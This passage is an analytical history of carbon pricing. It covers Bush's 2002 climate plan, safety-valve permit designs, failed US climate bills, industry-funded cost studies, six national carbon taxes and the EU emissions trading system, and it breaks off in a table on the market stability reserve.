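Glenn Hubbard, who chaired the president's Council of Economic Advisers, defended the plan with the economists' own research. Hubbard (2002), in *Testimony of R. Glenn Hubbard*, told a Senate committee that a ton cut later does nearly as much good as a ton cut now, and repeated the familiar points about worn-out equipment and better technology. He cited an estimate that a 30% cut in the near term would cost six times as much as a 15% cut. He also borrowed an analogy from Richard Schmalensee of MIT, one of the critics of the Berlin talks, and his colleagues. Someone who smells smoke should not wait for flames, but should not hose down the house at the first whiff either.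 Meeting the Kyoto target, Hubbard said, would be like sprinting the first miles of a marathon, after which the runner might be in such pain that she quit. (Canada later did quit, though without having sprinted.)

This was a fair account of the research on timing, but the economists had also recommended a carbon price from the start, and Bush's plan had none. Firms could earn transferable credits for voluntary cuts, which would count in their favour under any future policy. Hubbard compared these credits to car insurance. Such credits are valuable only if firms expect real limits to follow. Hubbard acknowledged that "because the program is voluntary, no one is compelled to do anything".

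| | The moderate hedge | Bush's 2002 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon price | $5 to $10 per ton of carbon in 2000, then rising | None |
| Early effect on emissions | Small in most of the seven models; about 10% below the expected path for Nordhaus | About 4.5% below the expected level in 2012 |
| Research | Intensive, on the climate and on low-carbon energy | $1.7 billion for science and $1.2 billion for technology in one year |
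| Date for revising policy | 2020 in the seven-model comparison | 2012 |
| Reason to tighten | The climate proves more sensitive, or the damage greater | The country is missing its target and "sound science" justifies more |
| Size of the tightening | A tax above $100 per ton of carbon | Not stated; it "may include" a market-based programme |

The lack of a carbon price mattered more than the difference in emissions, since most of the seven models had also recommended little early change in emissions. A government that already collects a small carbon tax can raise it when bad news comes, but one with only a voluntary registry must first persuade a legislature to create the tax, over the objections of those who would pay it.

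Bush promised a review in 2012, but his plan differed from the economists' models, in which governments tighten policy when they learn that climate change is worse than expected. Under his plan, extra measures depended on the country falling behind its own target as well as on the science. If the country met the target while the climate news got worse, only the phrase "as science justifies" pointed to further action, and he never said what finding would be enough. The country would probably meet the target, which was close to what forecasters expected anyway.

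In the same speech he proposed a firmer plan for sulphur dioxide, nitrogen oxides and mercury from power plants. It would have set binding caps, with a first set of limits in 2010 and a stricter set in 2018, and let firms trade permits under them. He praised the existing sulphur dioxide market for cutting pollution at about 80% less than the expected cost. He said that the science of CO2 was more complex and the technology less developed. This was true, but the economists had designed the hedge for those conditions.

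Jones and Seville (2002), in *We Can't Afford to "Wait and See" on Climate Changes*, criticised the administration's plan because the climate responds slowly. Humans were adding CO2 to the air about twice as fast as plants and oceans removed it, so the amount in the air would keep growing even after a 20% cut in emissions. They compared the administration to someone steering an ocean liner as if it were a sports car. They cited experiments by John Sterman of MIT and Linda Booth Sweeney of Harvard, in which most of the business students tested thought that lower emissions would quickly reduce the amount of CO2 in the air. Anyone who believes that will think waiting is much safer than it is. Even so, the first steps Jones and Seville recommended, such as hybrid cars and better industrial motors, were cheap.

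In April 2008 Bush said the country was on track to meet the 18% goal even as its economy had grown by 17%. In the same speech, which the White House published as *President Bush Discusses Climate Change* (2008), he set a new goal of stopping the growth of emissions by 2025, "so long as technology continues to advance". The second step, which in 2002 had depended on the science, now depended on technology. He still ruled out higher taxes and sudden cuts.

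Bush left office in January 2009, three years before the promised review. By 2012 a deep recession and a switch from coal to natural gas had left American emissions lower than in 2002, so the country beat the intensity target. The condition he had set for a market-based programme was therefore never met.

### A cap with a price ceiling

Economists had meanwhile worked out how to combine a Kyoto-style limit with a modest carbon price. Issuing a fixed number of tradable permits sets total emissions but leaves the permit price uncertain, and a tax does the reverse. Because the government doesn't know how much it will cost firms to cut emissions, the two policies can have different results.

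Pizer's *Prices vs. Quantities Revisited* (1997) showed how uncertain both future emissions and the effect of a carbon tax were. The IPCC's projections for emissions in 2025 ranged from 8.8 to 15.1 billion tons of carbon. Returning to the 1990 level of 7.4 billion would require a 16% cut at the low end of that range and a 51% cut at the high end. Estimates of how much a tax of $30 per ton of carbon would reduce emissions ranged from 10% to 40%.

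Martin Weitzman had worked out in 1974 which instrument is better when costs are uncertain. In his simplest case, the expected advantage of a tax over permits is

*σ² × (C − B) / (2 × C²)*

where *σ²* measures the uncertainty about costs, *C* is how steeply the cost of cutting one more ton rises as cuts deepen, and *B* is how steeply the benefit of cutting one more ton falls. The tax is better whenever *C* is larger than *B*. For CO2, *B* is close to zero, because warming depends on the accumulated stock and the last ton emitted in a year does about as much harm as the first. If cuts turn out to be expensive, it makes sense to cut less that year, and a tax allows this while a fixed cap doesn't.

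Pizer put the uncertainties into a version of Nordhaus's model. The best tax started at $7 per ton of carbon in 2010 and produced a net gain of $337 billion for the world. The best permit system produced a net gain of $69 billion, and a cap only slightly stricter than the best one led to large losses.

Pizer then tested a mixture of a cap and a tax, which other economists had suggested in the 1970s. The government hands out a fixed number of permits but also promises to sell more at a set "trigger" price, an arrangement now called a safety valve. The system works like an ordinary cap until permits reach that price, when firms buy extra permits from the government and it works like a tax. The best mixture did only slightly better than the best tax. Its main attraction was political, since a government can give the first permits free to firms that would otherwise fight the policy. A safety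 valve also makes a badly chosen cap much less costly. Pizer found that limiting emissions to their 1990 level did far better with a trigger price of $100 per ton of carbon than with none.

In 1997 Warwick McKibbin and Peter Wilcoxen proposed a much lower trigger price, $10 per ton of carbon. At that price the government would almost certainly have sold extra permits, so despite its Kyoto-style target the plan would have worked as a small carbon tax. The tax would have been at the upper end of the range that the seven modelling teams had favoured as an opening rate. McKibbin and Wilcoxen thought the 1990 target unrealistic.

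The safety valve reached Congress in the Low Carbon Economy Act, which Senators Jeff Bingaman and Arlen Specter introduced in July 2007. They proposed to bring emissions back to the 2006 level by 2020 and to the 1990 level by 2030. A firm without enough permits could instead pay $12 for each ton of CO2 in 2012, and this price would rise each year by 5% more than inflation. After 18 years it would be

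*12 × 1.05¹⁸ = about $29 per ton in 2030*

The bill could have cost the household in Nordhaus's example, whose electricity produces 8 tons of CO2 a year, at most $96 in 2012 and about $230 in 2030. The starting price equals $44 per ton of carbon, several times the $5 to $10 in the seven-model comparison even after adjusting for inflation. But the bill followed the same pattern of a price known in advance that starts low enough to bear and then rises. The bill's weakness was that firms would pay the fee and emit more than the cap allowed if cuts proved expensive. Neither chamber voted on it.

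### The bills that failed

The Senate twice rejected bills with firmer caps. In 2003, the Republican John McCain and the Democrat Joseph Lieberman introduced a bill to create a national system of emissions trading, which lost by 55 votes to 43. A second version lost by 60 to 38 in 2005. *Weaponizing economics* (Franta, 2021), a history of the consultants whom the oil industry hired to estimate the costs of climate policy, reports both votes.

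At the end of 2007 Lieberman tried again with the Republican John Warner. Their bill reached the Senate floor in June 2008, when gasoline cost about $4 a gallon. Republican opponents argued it would damage the economy, and its supporters did not get the 60 votes they needed to end debate.

The House of Representatives passed a bill by Henry Waxman and Edward Markey in June 2009, by 219 votes to 212. It aimed to cut emissions to 17% below their 2005 level by 2020 and 83% below it by 2050. In the Senate, nearly all Republicans opposed such a bill, and so did some Democrats from states that depended on coal or manufacturing. Unemployment was above 9%. The Democratic leaders gave up in July 2010 without holding a vote. President Obama turned instead to regulating CO2 under the Clean Air Act, which Bush had refused to do in 2001.

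The Senate never voted on the economists' advice, because nobody brought a small, slowly rising carbon price to the floor. Such a price had few natural supporters, since people who wanted strong climate policy preferred a binding cap on emissions and those who wanted none objected to any new charge on energy.

### The economists whom the oil industry paid

Opponents of these bills kept quoting Charles River Associates, the firm Hagel had cited in 1997. Senator James Inhofe of Oklahoma called it renowned and quoted it against the 2003, 2005 and Lieberman-Warner bills. In 2009 Representative Virginia Foxx called it independent when she said the Waxman-Markey bill would eliminate more than two million jobs a year.

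The firm had worked for the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's main trade association, since 1991. Franta, a historian at Stanford when he wrote the study, traced the relationship through the consultants' published reports, the *Congressional Record*, hearings, newspapers and the oil trade press. He also interviewed one of the consultants, Paul Bernstein. The others he names are David Montgomery, who had worked at the Congressional Budget Office and the government's energy statistics agency, and Thomas Rutherford. The institute paid for reports before and after Kyoto, and for one that Montgomery wrote at another firm in 1993 against President Clinton's energy tax. Carmakers paid for another report in 1997. When President Trump announced in 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris climate agreement, he relied on a study by Montgomery, Bernstein and others, funded by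 a business group, the American Council for Capital Formation.

The 1997 model assumed that the economy was already working as well as it could, so any limit on emissions had to cost something. The model raised energy prices until firms and households met the limit, mostly by using less energy. It also assumed that clean energy would always cost six times as much as fossil fuel, or four times in the optimistic case. Holding the rich countries' emissions at or somewhat below their 1990 level therefore required a carbon price of $200 to $350 per ton in 2010 and $430 to $580 in 2030. Manne and Richels had expected carbon-free energy to take over by about 2030 at $200 per ton, less than half the model's price for that year.

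Franta also objects that the consultants counted the costs of climate policy and none of its benefits. The academics' four-model study of the Berlin proposals left out benefits too. It found losses of 2.4% of output for a 20% cut in emissions by 2010, while the consultants' 1996 report put them at 3.5% for the same cut by 2005. But the academics used their figures to compare ways of reaching one target, while the oil industry used the consultants' figures to argue against having a target. Bernstein made the same distinction to Franta. He still believed the analyses were sound, but said the models should have compared policies with equal climate results, and he regretted that he could not tell "the whole story". At a press conference in 1993, a questioner asked Montgomery whether his report on the energy tax was independent and would survive peer review, or had been made to meet the client's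 expectations. He replied that it was "certainly the first".

The reports disclosed who had paid for them, but people who quoted them often left this out. In a 1992 letter to the *New York Times*, William O'Keefe of the Petroleum Institute called Charles River Associates "an economics research organization" without mentioning that his employer had commissioned the study. Mobil also omitted the funding when it promoted the 1997 report in the same newspaper.

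Franta concludes that the firm played a key role in defeating American climate policy. He has strong evidence that politicians used its numbers for two decades, but weaker evidence that the numbers determined the outcome of any vote, because opponents also had the support of labour unions and farm groups, and could point to doubts about the science and the exemption of China. Franta discloses that he has worked as a consulting expert in climate lawsuits, to which his findings may be relevant. That is a reason to check his interpretation closely, but not to doubt who commissioned the reports.

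The oil companies also used the argument about timing. In October 1997 Lee Raymond, Exxon's chairman and chief executive, spoke to the World Petroleum Congress in Beijing. Raymond (1997), in *Energy*, said there was time to understand the climate better. He thought it "highly unlikely" that temperatures in the middle of the 21st century would depend much on whether governments acted at once or "20 years from now". He also said that the earth was cooler than it had been 20 years before, and asked Asian governments to work with the industry to resist restrictions.

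Raymond's point about mid-century temperatures had some basis, since the path of delayed cuts that Wigley, Richels and Edmonds had drawn led to only slightly more warming. But that path required much steeper cuts afterwards, which Raymond did not promise. He also cited no climate economist. The consultants' report for the carmakers went further, claiming that the world could hold CO2 at 350 parts per million and still let emissions grow until 2020, although the concentration had already passed 350 by 1990.

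The academics are harder to separate from the industry by funding alone. The National Science Foundation, a government agency, paid for Pizer's work on the safety valve. Richels worked for the research body of the electric utilities, which burned much of the country's coal. Fossil fuel companies are among the sponsors of MIT's Joint Program on the Science and Policy of Global Change and of the Energy Modeling Forum, which ran the seven-model comparison. Charles River Associates also took part in the forum. Franta reports no industry payment to Nordhaus. In 1983 Nordhaus had suggested that adapting to a warmer world would probably be more economical than taxing fossil fuels, but by 1992 he was recommending a tax.

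Academic work got the same treatment in Congress. In 2013 Inhofe told the Senate that the consultants and the MIT programme had both estimated that emissions trading would cost $300 billion to $400 billion a year, and that the cost had therefore never been much debated.

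## Carbon and energy taxes designed to start low and rise

Several governments outside the United States proposed or adopted carbon taxes that were meant to start low and rise, and in 1993 President Clinton asked Congress for a similar tax on energy. Six of these taxes are the most direct test of whether governments can start small and tighten later. Two never took effect. Sweden's has lasted 35 years, and its rate is now six times what it was at the start. British Columbia, Canada and Australia adopted carbon prices and later scrapped them.

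### Europe's tax on carbon and energy

The European Community, the forerunner of the European Union, had promised to bring its CO2 emissions back to their 1990 level by 2000. Its executive, the European Commission, wanted a tax to help meet that target. Under the plan described in Oil & Gas Journal's *European Energy Tax Proposal Advancing* (1991), the tax would start in January 1993 at $3 on a barrel of oil and rise by $1 a year to $10. Half of the tax was on a fuel's carbon content and half on its energy content, so nuclear power would have been taxed too.

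Burning a barrel of oil releases about 0.43 tons of CO2, so the tax on oil came to about $7 per ton of CO2 at the start and $23 by 2000. The opening rate was close to Cline's and at least two and a half times what the seven modelling teams had advised. The final rate was nearly as high as the $27 those teams reserved for bad news after 2020.

Koopman, Mors and Scherp, three of the Commission's economists, estimated the tax's cost in a chapter of the proceedings *Costs, Impacts, and Benefits of CO2 Mitigation* (edited by Kaya, Nakićenović and colleagues, 1993). If governments used the revenue to cut other taxes, output would probably be 0.5 to 1% lower over the first several years than without the tax. In one model, cutting income taxes left output 1.1% lower after five years, while cutting value added tax left it only 0.1% lower, because the cut held down prices.

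The burden would also have fallen mainly on a few industries. Energy made up more than a tenth of costs in only eight of 130 industrial sectors, which employed about 6% of industrial workers. Cement prices would have risen by 7 to 10%, and the prices of most services by less than 1%.

The industries facing the largest costs lobbied hard. According to *EEC industry plays dirty*, a May 1992 magazine report, they got the proposal weakened so that it would take full effect only if the Community's main trading partners adopted a similar tax. India Environment Portal's *USA, Gulf say no to carbon tax, EC nods meekly* reported that the United States, Japan and the oil-producing countries opposed such a tax. Germany's environment minister wanted Europe to go ahead alone.

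Europe also had to agree with itself. The draft needed the approval of every member state, as a British Treasury minister, Sir John Cope, told parliament in Hansard (1993), the official record of its debates. A year later, in Hansard (1994), he said that Britain could meet its promise under the UN climate convention without the tax and could not agree to it. Oil & Gas Journal's *EU Politics, Tax Interests Collide* gave Britain most of the credit for stopping the plan. (The same British government then failed to raise value added tax on heating fuel from 8% to 17.5%, after members of its own party turned against it.)

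European leaders dropped the common tax at their Essen summit in December 1994, according to European Voice (1996). Down To Earth's *Carbon tax plan crumbles* reports that environment ministers then left each country to take its own measures. In 2003 the EU adopted a weaker substitute, a directive setting minimum taxes on fuels, and in 2005 it opened a market in emission permits.

### Clinton's tax on energy content

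Clinton announced his tax in February 1993, as part of a plan to cut the federal deficit by $500 billion. The fullest account is *The BTU Tax Experience* (1994) by Dawn Erlandson of Friends of the Earth, an environmental group that wanted the tax. Erlandson writes that the administration ruled out a carbon tax because it needed the help of Senator Robert Byrd of West Virginia, a coal state. Byrd later sponsored the resolution against Kyoto. Clinton had also called a gasoline tax "back-breaking" during his campaign. That left a tax on the heat in each fuel, measured in British thermal units, or Btu.

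The Btu tax rate was 25.7 cents per million Btu, plus 34.2 cents on oil products, phased in over three years from July 1994, according to *The Btu tax is dead, long live the Btu tax*, a trade journal article. The full rate equaled about $2.70 per ton of CO2 for coal, $5 for natural gas and $8 for oil products, so the dirtiest fuel would have been taxed the least per ton. The tax's average rate was still the closest of the six to the small opening tax that the economists advised. It had no long-term schedule of increases, and an internal memo of February 1993, reproduced by the Eno Center for Transportation (1993), warned that inflation would erode a Btu tax unless Congress indexed it.

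The National Association of Manufacturers built a coalition of more than 1,000 members against the tax and said the tax would eliminate as many as 600,000 jobs. The American Petroleum Institute, which also paid for the Charles River Associates reports, pledged nearly $5 million to the campaign. An energy-efficiency group estimated that the tax would create at least 40,000 jobs, but few newspapers reported that figure.

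The administration made concessions early. It exempted ethanol to please senators from corn states, although the Senate had just rejected two amendments to do so, and it spared home heating oil from the higher rate. Every concession brought more requests for relief, including from aluminium makers, farmers and utilities that relied on hydropower. Large environmental groups decided that their members would no longer fight for what was left of the tax.

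The House passed the plan by 219 votes to 213. Charles Stenholm, a Texas Democrat, later said he had voted for it "because I knew it would never become law". Democrats had a majority of two on the Senate Finance Committee, which let David Boren of Oklahoma, an oil state, block the tax on his own. Clinton gave it up in June (Crow 1993, *Clinton's BTU Tax*). Congress instead raised the gasoline tax by 4.3 cents a gallon, about $5 per ton of CO2, and had not raised it again thirty years later.

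### Sweden

Sweden's carbon tax, the most successful of the six taxes, started high and rose in steps. It was introduced in 1991, on top of an older energy tax, at 250 kronor per ton of CO2. That was about $38 at the exchange rate of the time, some fourteen times the highest opening tax in the seven-model comparison. In 2026 the rate for coal and natural gas is 1,520 kronor, or about €138, according to Government Offices of Sweden's *Sweden's carbon tax*.

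*The Effect of Carbon Pricing on Firm Emissions* (Martinsson, Strömberg and colleagues, 2023) traces a quite different path for industry. In 1991 and 1992, no manufacturer had to pay more than a set share of its sales. A heavy emitter that reached this cap paid a large bill but nothing for each additional ton, so the tax gave it no reason to cut emissions. In 1993 the government removed the caps and lowered the industrial rate to about 84 kronor a ton. In 1997 it raised the rate to about 190 kronor and gave a three-quarters discount on tax beyond 0.8% of sales. Makers of cement, lime and glass effectively paid nothing for an extra ton until the European permit market opened. The government phased out the tax for plants in that market between 2008 and 2011, and ended the lower rate for the remaining firms by 2018.

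Drivers and households paid the full rate, and the government offset this by cutting other taxes. The 1991 carbon tax was part of a wider reform that shifted taxation from labour to pollution. The biggest increases came between 2000 and 2004, when the rate rose from 370 to 910 kronor while the government cut taxes on work. Sweden also abolished its inheritance tax in 2004 (Tax Foundation, *Looking Back on 30 Years of Carbon Taxes in Sweden*, 2023). Carbon tax revenue goes into the general budget, with none reserved for climate policy.

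Because the exemptions changed so often, Martinsson and colleagues could compare firms that faced different rates in the same year. In the most polluting sectors, firms above the cap emitted about 18% more per krona of sales in 1991 and 1992 than before the tax, while emissions per krona stayed level at firms that paid for each extra ton. When the 1993 reform cut the rate for the firms that paid for each extra ton, their emissions per krona rose by about 45%, from a low base.

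Sweden's manufacturing emissions fell by 31% between 1990 and 2015. The researchers calculate that emissions in 2015 would have been roughly 30% higher without carbon pricing, including European permits, and would have fallen much further without the exemptions. By their estimates, carbon pricing could account for anywhere from a third of the fall to nearly all of it.

For transport, *Cars, Carbon Taxes and CO2 Emissions* (Andersson 2017) compared Sweden with a weighted mix of other rich countries whose transport emissions had followed the same course before the tax. Sweden's transport emissions were about 11% lower than the mix in an average year after the tax. Sweden had also begun to charge value added tax on fuel, and Andersson attributes 6 of the 11 percentage points to the carbon tax alone. The published version, *Carbon Taxes and CO2 Emissions* (Andersson 2019), adds that drivers reacted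 three times as strongly to the tax as to an equal change in the market price of fuel.

Yu (2024), a replication also titled *Carbon Taxes and CO2 Emissions*, lowered the 11% estimate to 7.7%. The same method gave a reduction of only 2.4% for Norway's transport emissions, too small to distinguish from no effect, and an inconclusive result for Sweden's total emissions. The tax clearly reduced emissions in the sectors that paid it, but how much it lowered the national total is still uncertain.

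In 2026 even Sweden proposed to cut its carbon tax, after conflict in the Middle East drove up oil prices. KPMG's *Sweden* (2026) reported that the government wanted to lower the tax on petrol and diesel by 2.40 kronor a litre from July to November. That is roughly 900 to 1,000 kronor per ton of CO2. The EU had to approve the cut because it took Swedish fuel taxes below the 2003 minimum. The Council of the European Union's *Council Implementing Decision* (2026) warns that such cuts tend to raise demand for fossil fuel and should be strictly limited in time.

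The fuel tax cut ended on 30 November. By then three centre-right parties had presented a budget that would lower the taxes again, to the EU minimum, for the first half of 2027. Elander (2026), in *Nya Tidöbudgeten ökar utsläppen med 100 000 ton*, puts the extra emissions at about 100,000 tons of CO2 and the cost at nearly 2 billion kronor. Parliament has not yet voted on the budget.

### British Columbia, Canada and Australia

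British Columbia's tax came closest to a textbook design. Gordon Campbell's centre-right government introduced it in July 2008 at C$10 per ton of CO2, rising on a published schedule by C$5 a year to C$30 in 2012. The tax covered nearly all fuel burning, and the province returned the revenue through lower income and business taxes and a credit for poorer households. The left-leaning opposition, the New Democratic Party, campaigned against the tax in the 2009 election and lost.

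The scheduled increases ended in 2012, and the rate stayed at C$30 for almost six years. The New Democrats, by then in office, started raising it again in 2018. From 2019 a federal law required every province to charge at least a national minimum, and British Columbia's rate rose with that minimum to C$80 in 2024.

The federal fuel charge applied in provinces without an adequate carbon price of their own. It started at C$20 in April 2019 and was due to rise by C$10 a year to C$50 in 2022. In December 2020 Justin Trudeau's government announced that it would then rise by C$15 a year to C$170 in 2030. About 90% of the revenue went back to households in equal payments, and most households received more than they paid in the charge itself.

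In October 2023, when prices were high, Trudeau exempted home heating oil from the carbon charge for three years, which mostly helped the Atlantic provinces. Other provinces demanded the same for natural gas, and the Conservative leader, Pierre Poilievre, promised to abolish the charge. On 14 March 2025, shortly after succeeding Trudeau as prime minister, Mark Carney cut the rate to zero by cabinet order, which removed the issue before an election. According to Andersen's *Canada to Remove Consumer Carbon Price Effective April 1, 2025*, the last rebate was worth up to C$456 to a family of four.

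British Columbia's legislature ended the province's own consumer carbon tax on the last sitting day before the new fiscal year. "We can't be the only province in Canada with a ..." Premier David Eby said in The Tyee's *BC Kills Toxic Consumer Carbon Tax* (2025). In 1992, European industry had also complained about acting alone. The Government of British Columbia (2025) called the tax an important tool that had become "too politically divisive". The province and the federal government both kept their carbon prices for large industrial emitters.

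In a 2015 review of the early studies, Brian Murray and Nicholas Rivers concluded that the British Columbian tax had lowered emissions by 5 to 15%. Martinsson and colleagues cite smaller estimates from later studies, one of a 4% reduction and another of little effect outside transport. There is no settled estimate for the federal charge, which lasted six years and overlapped with a pandemic. The Canadian Climate Institute, a research body, forecast that the charge would deliver 8 to 14% of the country's emission cuts by 2030.

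Australian Prime Minister Julia Gillard promised before the 2010 election that her government would not introduce a carbon tax. She then needed the Greens' support to govern, and in July 2012 her government introduced a price of A$23 per ton for the few hundred largest emitters. The price was to rise by 2.5% a year above inflation and become a traded permit price in 2015. The government gave free permits to exporters exposed to foreign competition, raised benefits, and tripled the income people could earn before paying tax.

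Tony Abbott, the opposition leader, made repealing the carbon price the centre of his 2013 campaign and won. Parliament abolished the price in July 2014, and Abbott's government replaced it with a fund that paid firms to cut emissions. Marianne O'Gorman and Frank Jotzo of the Australian National University estimated that the price had raised household electricity bills by about 10% and cut the power sector's emissions by 11 to 17 million tons over its two years, or about 3 to 6% a year.

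### The six side by side

The table gives all rates per ton of CO2, with the opening rates also in US dollars at the exchange rates of the time. The figures for the two taxes that never took effect are calculated from the carbon content of each fuel.

| Tax | Starting rate | Planned path | Actual path | What changed its course | Best estimate of its effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Community, proposed 1992 | $7 on oil, 1993 | $23 on oil by 2000 | Never began | Industry lobbying, a condition on trading partners, British opposition | None |
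| United States, proposed 1993 | About $1 on coal and $3 on oil products, 1994 | About $2.70 and $8 by 1996 | Never began; a gasoline tax worth about $5 replaced it | Business campaign, one senator's vote | None |
| Sweden, from 1991 | 250 kronor ($38) | No long-run schedule | 910 kronor in 2004, 1,520 in 2026 | Industry rate cut in 1993; temporary cut for motor fuel in 2026 | Transport emissions 8–11% lower, together with value added tax on fuel; manufacturing emissions 30% higher without carbon pricing |
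| British Columbia, 2008–2025 | C$10 (US$10) | C$30 by 2012 | C$30 until 2018, C$80 in 2024, then zero for consumers | Freeze, then the end of the federal requirement | 5–15% lower in early studies, about 4% or less in later ones |
| Canada, 2019–2025 | C$20 (US$15) | C$50 by 2022, later C$170 by 2030 | C$80 in 2024, then zero | Cost of living, opposition campaign, new prime minister | No settled estimate |
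| Australia, 2012–2014 | A$23 (US$24) | 2.5% a year above inflation, market price from 2015 | A$24.15 in 2013, then repealed | Change of government | Power-sector emissions 3–6% lower |

All four taxes that took effect started well above the seven teams' first-year tax, even after allowing for inflation, and three also started well above Europe's planned $7. These governments therefore tried something steeper than the moderate hedge. Apart from Clinton's tax, which never became law, the six cases provide little evidence of how a very small tax would have fared.

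### What kept a tax in place

A published schedule helped British Columbia raise its tax from C$10 to C$30 on time, despite a hostile election. Opponents need votes to stop an increase that is already scheduled, but once the schedule ends, supporters need votes for any further increase, which in British Columbia took until 2018. Opponents also know when each scheduled increase will come, and Canada's annual increase on 1 April became an occasion for protest. Sweden raised its tax without a long schedule, in bursts, mostly when it could offer cuts to other taxes.

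Canada came closest to following through on a rising carbon price, as the economists' models assume governments will. In 2020 its government replaced a price path ending at C$50 with one ending at more than three times that, to meet a stricter emissions target. Only two of the steeper increases took effect before Carney ended the charge. Policy changed in response to news about household budgets, as it did in Sweden in 2026, whereas governments in the models respond only to news about the climate.

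Returning the revenue to the public did not reliably protect a carbon tax. British Columbia and Australia cut income taxes and Canada sent payments, but all three repealed their carbon taxes. Surveys by Matto Mildenberger and colleagues, published in 2022, found little sign that the Canadian rebates had increased support for the charge. Sweden put the revenue into its general budget, which may even have helped its tax survive, since a government that abolishes such a tax must replace the revenue. Martinsson and colleagues note that the Swedish state relied heavily on its environmental taxes. Canada's charge financed little besides the rebates, so ending both left almost no gap in the budget.

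Sweden's generous exemptions weakened its tax where emissions were highest, but they probably also helped it avoid a fight with the steel and paper industries. Clinton's exemptions did much less to reduce opposition, because he granted them after the fight had started, and each one showed the next lobby that he would yield. Trudeau's exemption for heating oil had a similar result. Timing seems to explain the difference, though Australia offered its exporters free permits from the first day and still repealed its carbon price within two years.

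Within the same few weeks, Canada and British Columbia both scrapped the carbon charge that people saw when they bought fuel and kept the one on large factories. This is an unusually clean comparison of a visible tax with a less visible one. Ontario's government had ordered filling stations to put stickers about the federal charge on their pumps. Australia charged its carbon price to companies, but voters still blamed it for their electricity bills. Whether people notice a tax depends partly on how hard politicians work to draw attention to it.

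Agreement between political parties is the explanation that best fits the outcomes. Martinsson and colleagues describe a commitment to environmental taxation across Sweden's political divide, and little lobbying against climate policy, perhaps because the country has no significant fossil fuels. In Canada and Australia the main opposition party promised repeal, and British Columbia's tax ended once the province's governing party gave up on it. In the US Senate, the Republicans on the Finance Committee were solidly opposed, so a single Democrat could block the tax. Europe's unanimity rule required the most agreement. But this explanation comes close to restating the result, since parties find it easier to agree on a tax that few voters or industries resent.

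Six cases are too few to show which of these conditions matters most. There are at least five candidates, and only Sweden's tax survived, so anything peculiar to Sweden could explain its survival equally well. Outside the six, Norway has kept a carbon tax since 1991 although it is a large oil producer, so a lack of fossil fuels can't be essential. But Norway, like Sweden, is a rich Nordic country that was used to high taxes, so neither case is much evidence of how a carbon tax would last in a country where voters dislike taxes in general.

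## The European emissions trading system

The European Community's proposed carbon tax needed the approval of every member state and never got it. Emissions trading counted as environmental law, so it needed only the approval of the European Parliament and a large majority of member states, which it got in 2003. The market opened in 2005 with far too many permits. Its rules have since become much stricter, which makes it the clearest large case of the follow-through that the moderate hedge relies on. But the tightening took more than a decade, and in 2026 the European Commission proposed to relax it.

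### How the market works

The EU caps the total emissions of power stations, factories, airlines and, since 2024, shipping companies. It issues permits up to that cap, each for one ton of CO2 or the equivalent in another greenhouse gas. Every year, each company must hand in enough permits to cover its emissions, and a company that runs short can buy more from one that has extra. The fine for falling short was €40 a ton at first and €100 from 2008 (Bayer and Aklin, 2020, *The European Union Emissions Trading System reduced CO2 emissions despite low prices*).

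The system covers about 40% of the EU's emissions. Governments auction about 57% of the permits and give away the rest, according to Dwyer's *What the EU's carbon market review means for climate action* (2026). Power companies mostly have to buy theirs. The free permits go largely to industries such as steel, which might otherwise move production abroad because their foreign competitors may pay no carbon price. Since 2013 the number of free permits a plant gets has depended on how much the cleanest plants in its industry emit per ton of product, so a dirtier plant has to buy more.

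Suppose a factory emits 100,000 tons a year and gets 60,000 permits free. At €75 a permit, it must pay €3 million to cover the other 40,000 tons. If it can avoid 10,000 tons for €50 a ton, it spends €500,000 and saves €750,000 on permits. A factory with more free permits than it needs has the same reason to cut, because each ton it avoids leaves it another permit to sell.

Free permits seem to weaken the incentive in practice, though in theory they don't. *The effect of the EU Emission Trading Scheme on emissions* (Bogachev and Venmans, 2026) cites a study of 2017 to 2019, when the permit price rose suddenly. In that study, firms that got few free permits cut their emissions by 7% more than firms that got many.

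The cap falls each year by a percentage of a fixed starting amount, not of the previous year's cap, so it eventually reaches zero. From 2013 the rate was about 1.7%, which would have brought the cap to zero around 2070. The rate rose to 2.2% in 2021 and 4.3% in 2024, and it is due to reach 4.4% in 2028. On that path the EU would issue the last new permits around 2039.

### The price from 2005 to 2026

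Governments handed out the first permits before anyone had reliable figures for what the plants emitted, and firms had good reason to overstate their emissions. About 12,000 plants received permits for roughly 2.2 billion tons a year. When the actual emissions for 2005 were published, traders learned there were too many permits, and the price collapsed. Because firms could not carry the surplus over into the next trading period, the price was zero by December 2007.

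From 2008 the caps were tighter and firms could save unused permits for later. Then the financial crisis cut output, which reduced demand for permits, and subsidies for renewable energy lowered demand further. Firms also used about 1.1 billion cheap foreign credits, many of them from Kyoto's Clean Development Mechanism. By the end of 2012 they held 1.75 billion spare permits, more than an average year's emissions in the period that followed. The foreign credits equalled almost two thirds of that surplus. The price stayed below €10 from January 2012 to January 2018 and was about €5 for much of that time.

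Most observers took this as a sign that the market had failed, but €5 was not low by the standard of the 1990s advice. The seven modelling teams had recommended an opening tax of $1.40 to $2.70 per ton of CO2, which is still less than $5 after inflation. Their hedge also kept the price low until about 2020. Critics were comparing the permit price with the social cost of carbon (the estimated damage in money from one more ton of CO2) or with the price they thought would make firms invest in clean technology.

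To repair the system, the EU first postponed the auction of 900 million permits. In 2015 it agreed on a reserve to absorb the surplus, and in 2018 it passed a law that made the cap fall faster from 2021 and provided for cancelling surplus permits. The price quadrupled to about €20 in the second half of 2018. Bayer and Aklin credit the postponed auctions, but the timing fits the 2018 law better, because the postponements had begun in 2014 with little visible effect.

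The pandemic pushed the permit price down to €16.35 in 2020, as the Niskanen Center, an American think tank, noted. The price recovered quickly and passed €80 in 2021, when the EU adopted a stricter climate target for 2030. It briefly touched €100 in 2023, according to DataHub's *How Europe’s carbon market reshaped industrial emissions*. In April 2025 it was €63, as Twidale reported for Reuters, about a quarter below its January peak. The European Commission's *Questions and answers on the EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS) review* (2026) values 400 million permits at about €30 billion, which implies a price of about €75 in July 2026.

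At that price, permits for the 8 tons of CO2 from Nordhaus's household electricity would cost €600 a year. The price is also higher, even after inflation, than the $27 per ton at which the modelling teams' taxes for bad news began. It rose from €5 to €80 in about four years, while a similar rise after bad news took ten in Yohe's model. But the models applied their tax to the whole world, and this price covers less than half of one region's emissions. Europe also tightened its system to fix a surplus of permits and then to meet new targets, not because some uncertainty about the climate had been resolved.

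### The market stability reserve

The reserve has operated since 2019. Each spring the Commission publishes the number of permits in circulation, meaning those that companies could still use. A formula based on that number determines any change to auctions over the twelve months from September.

| Permits in circulation | Change to auctions |
|---|---|
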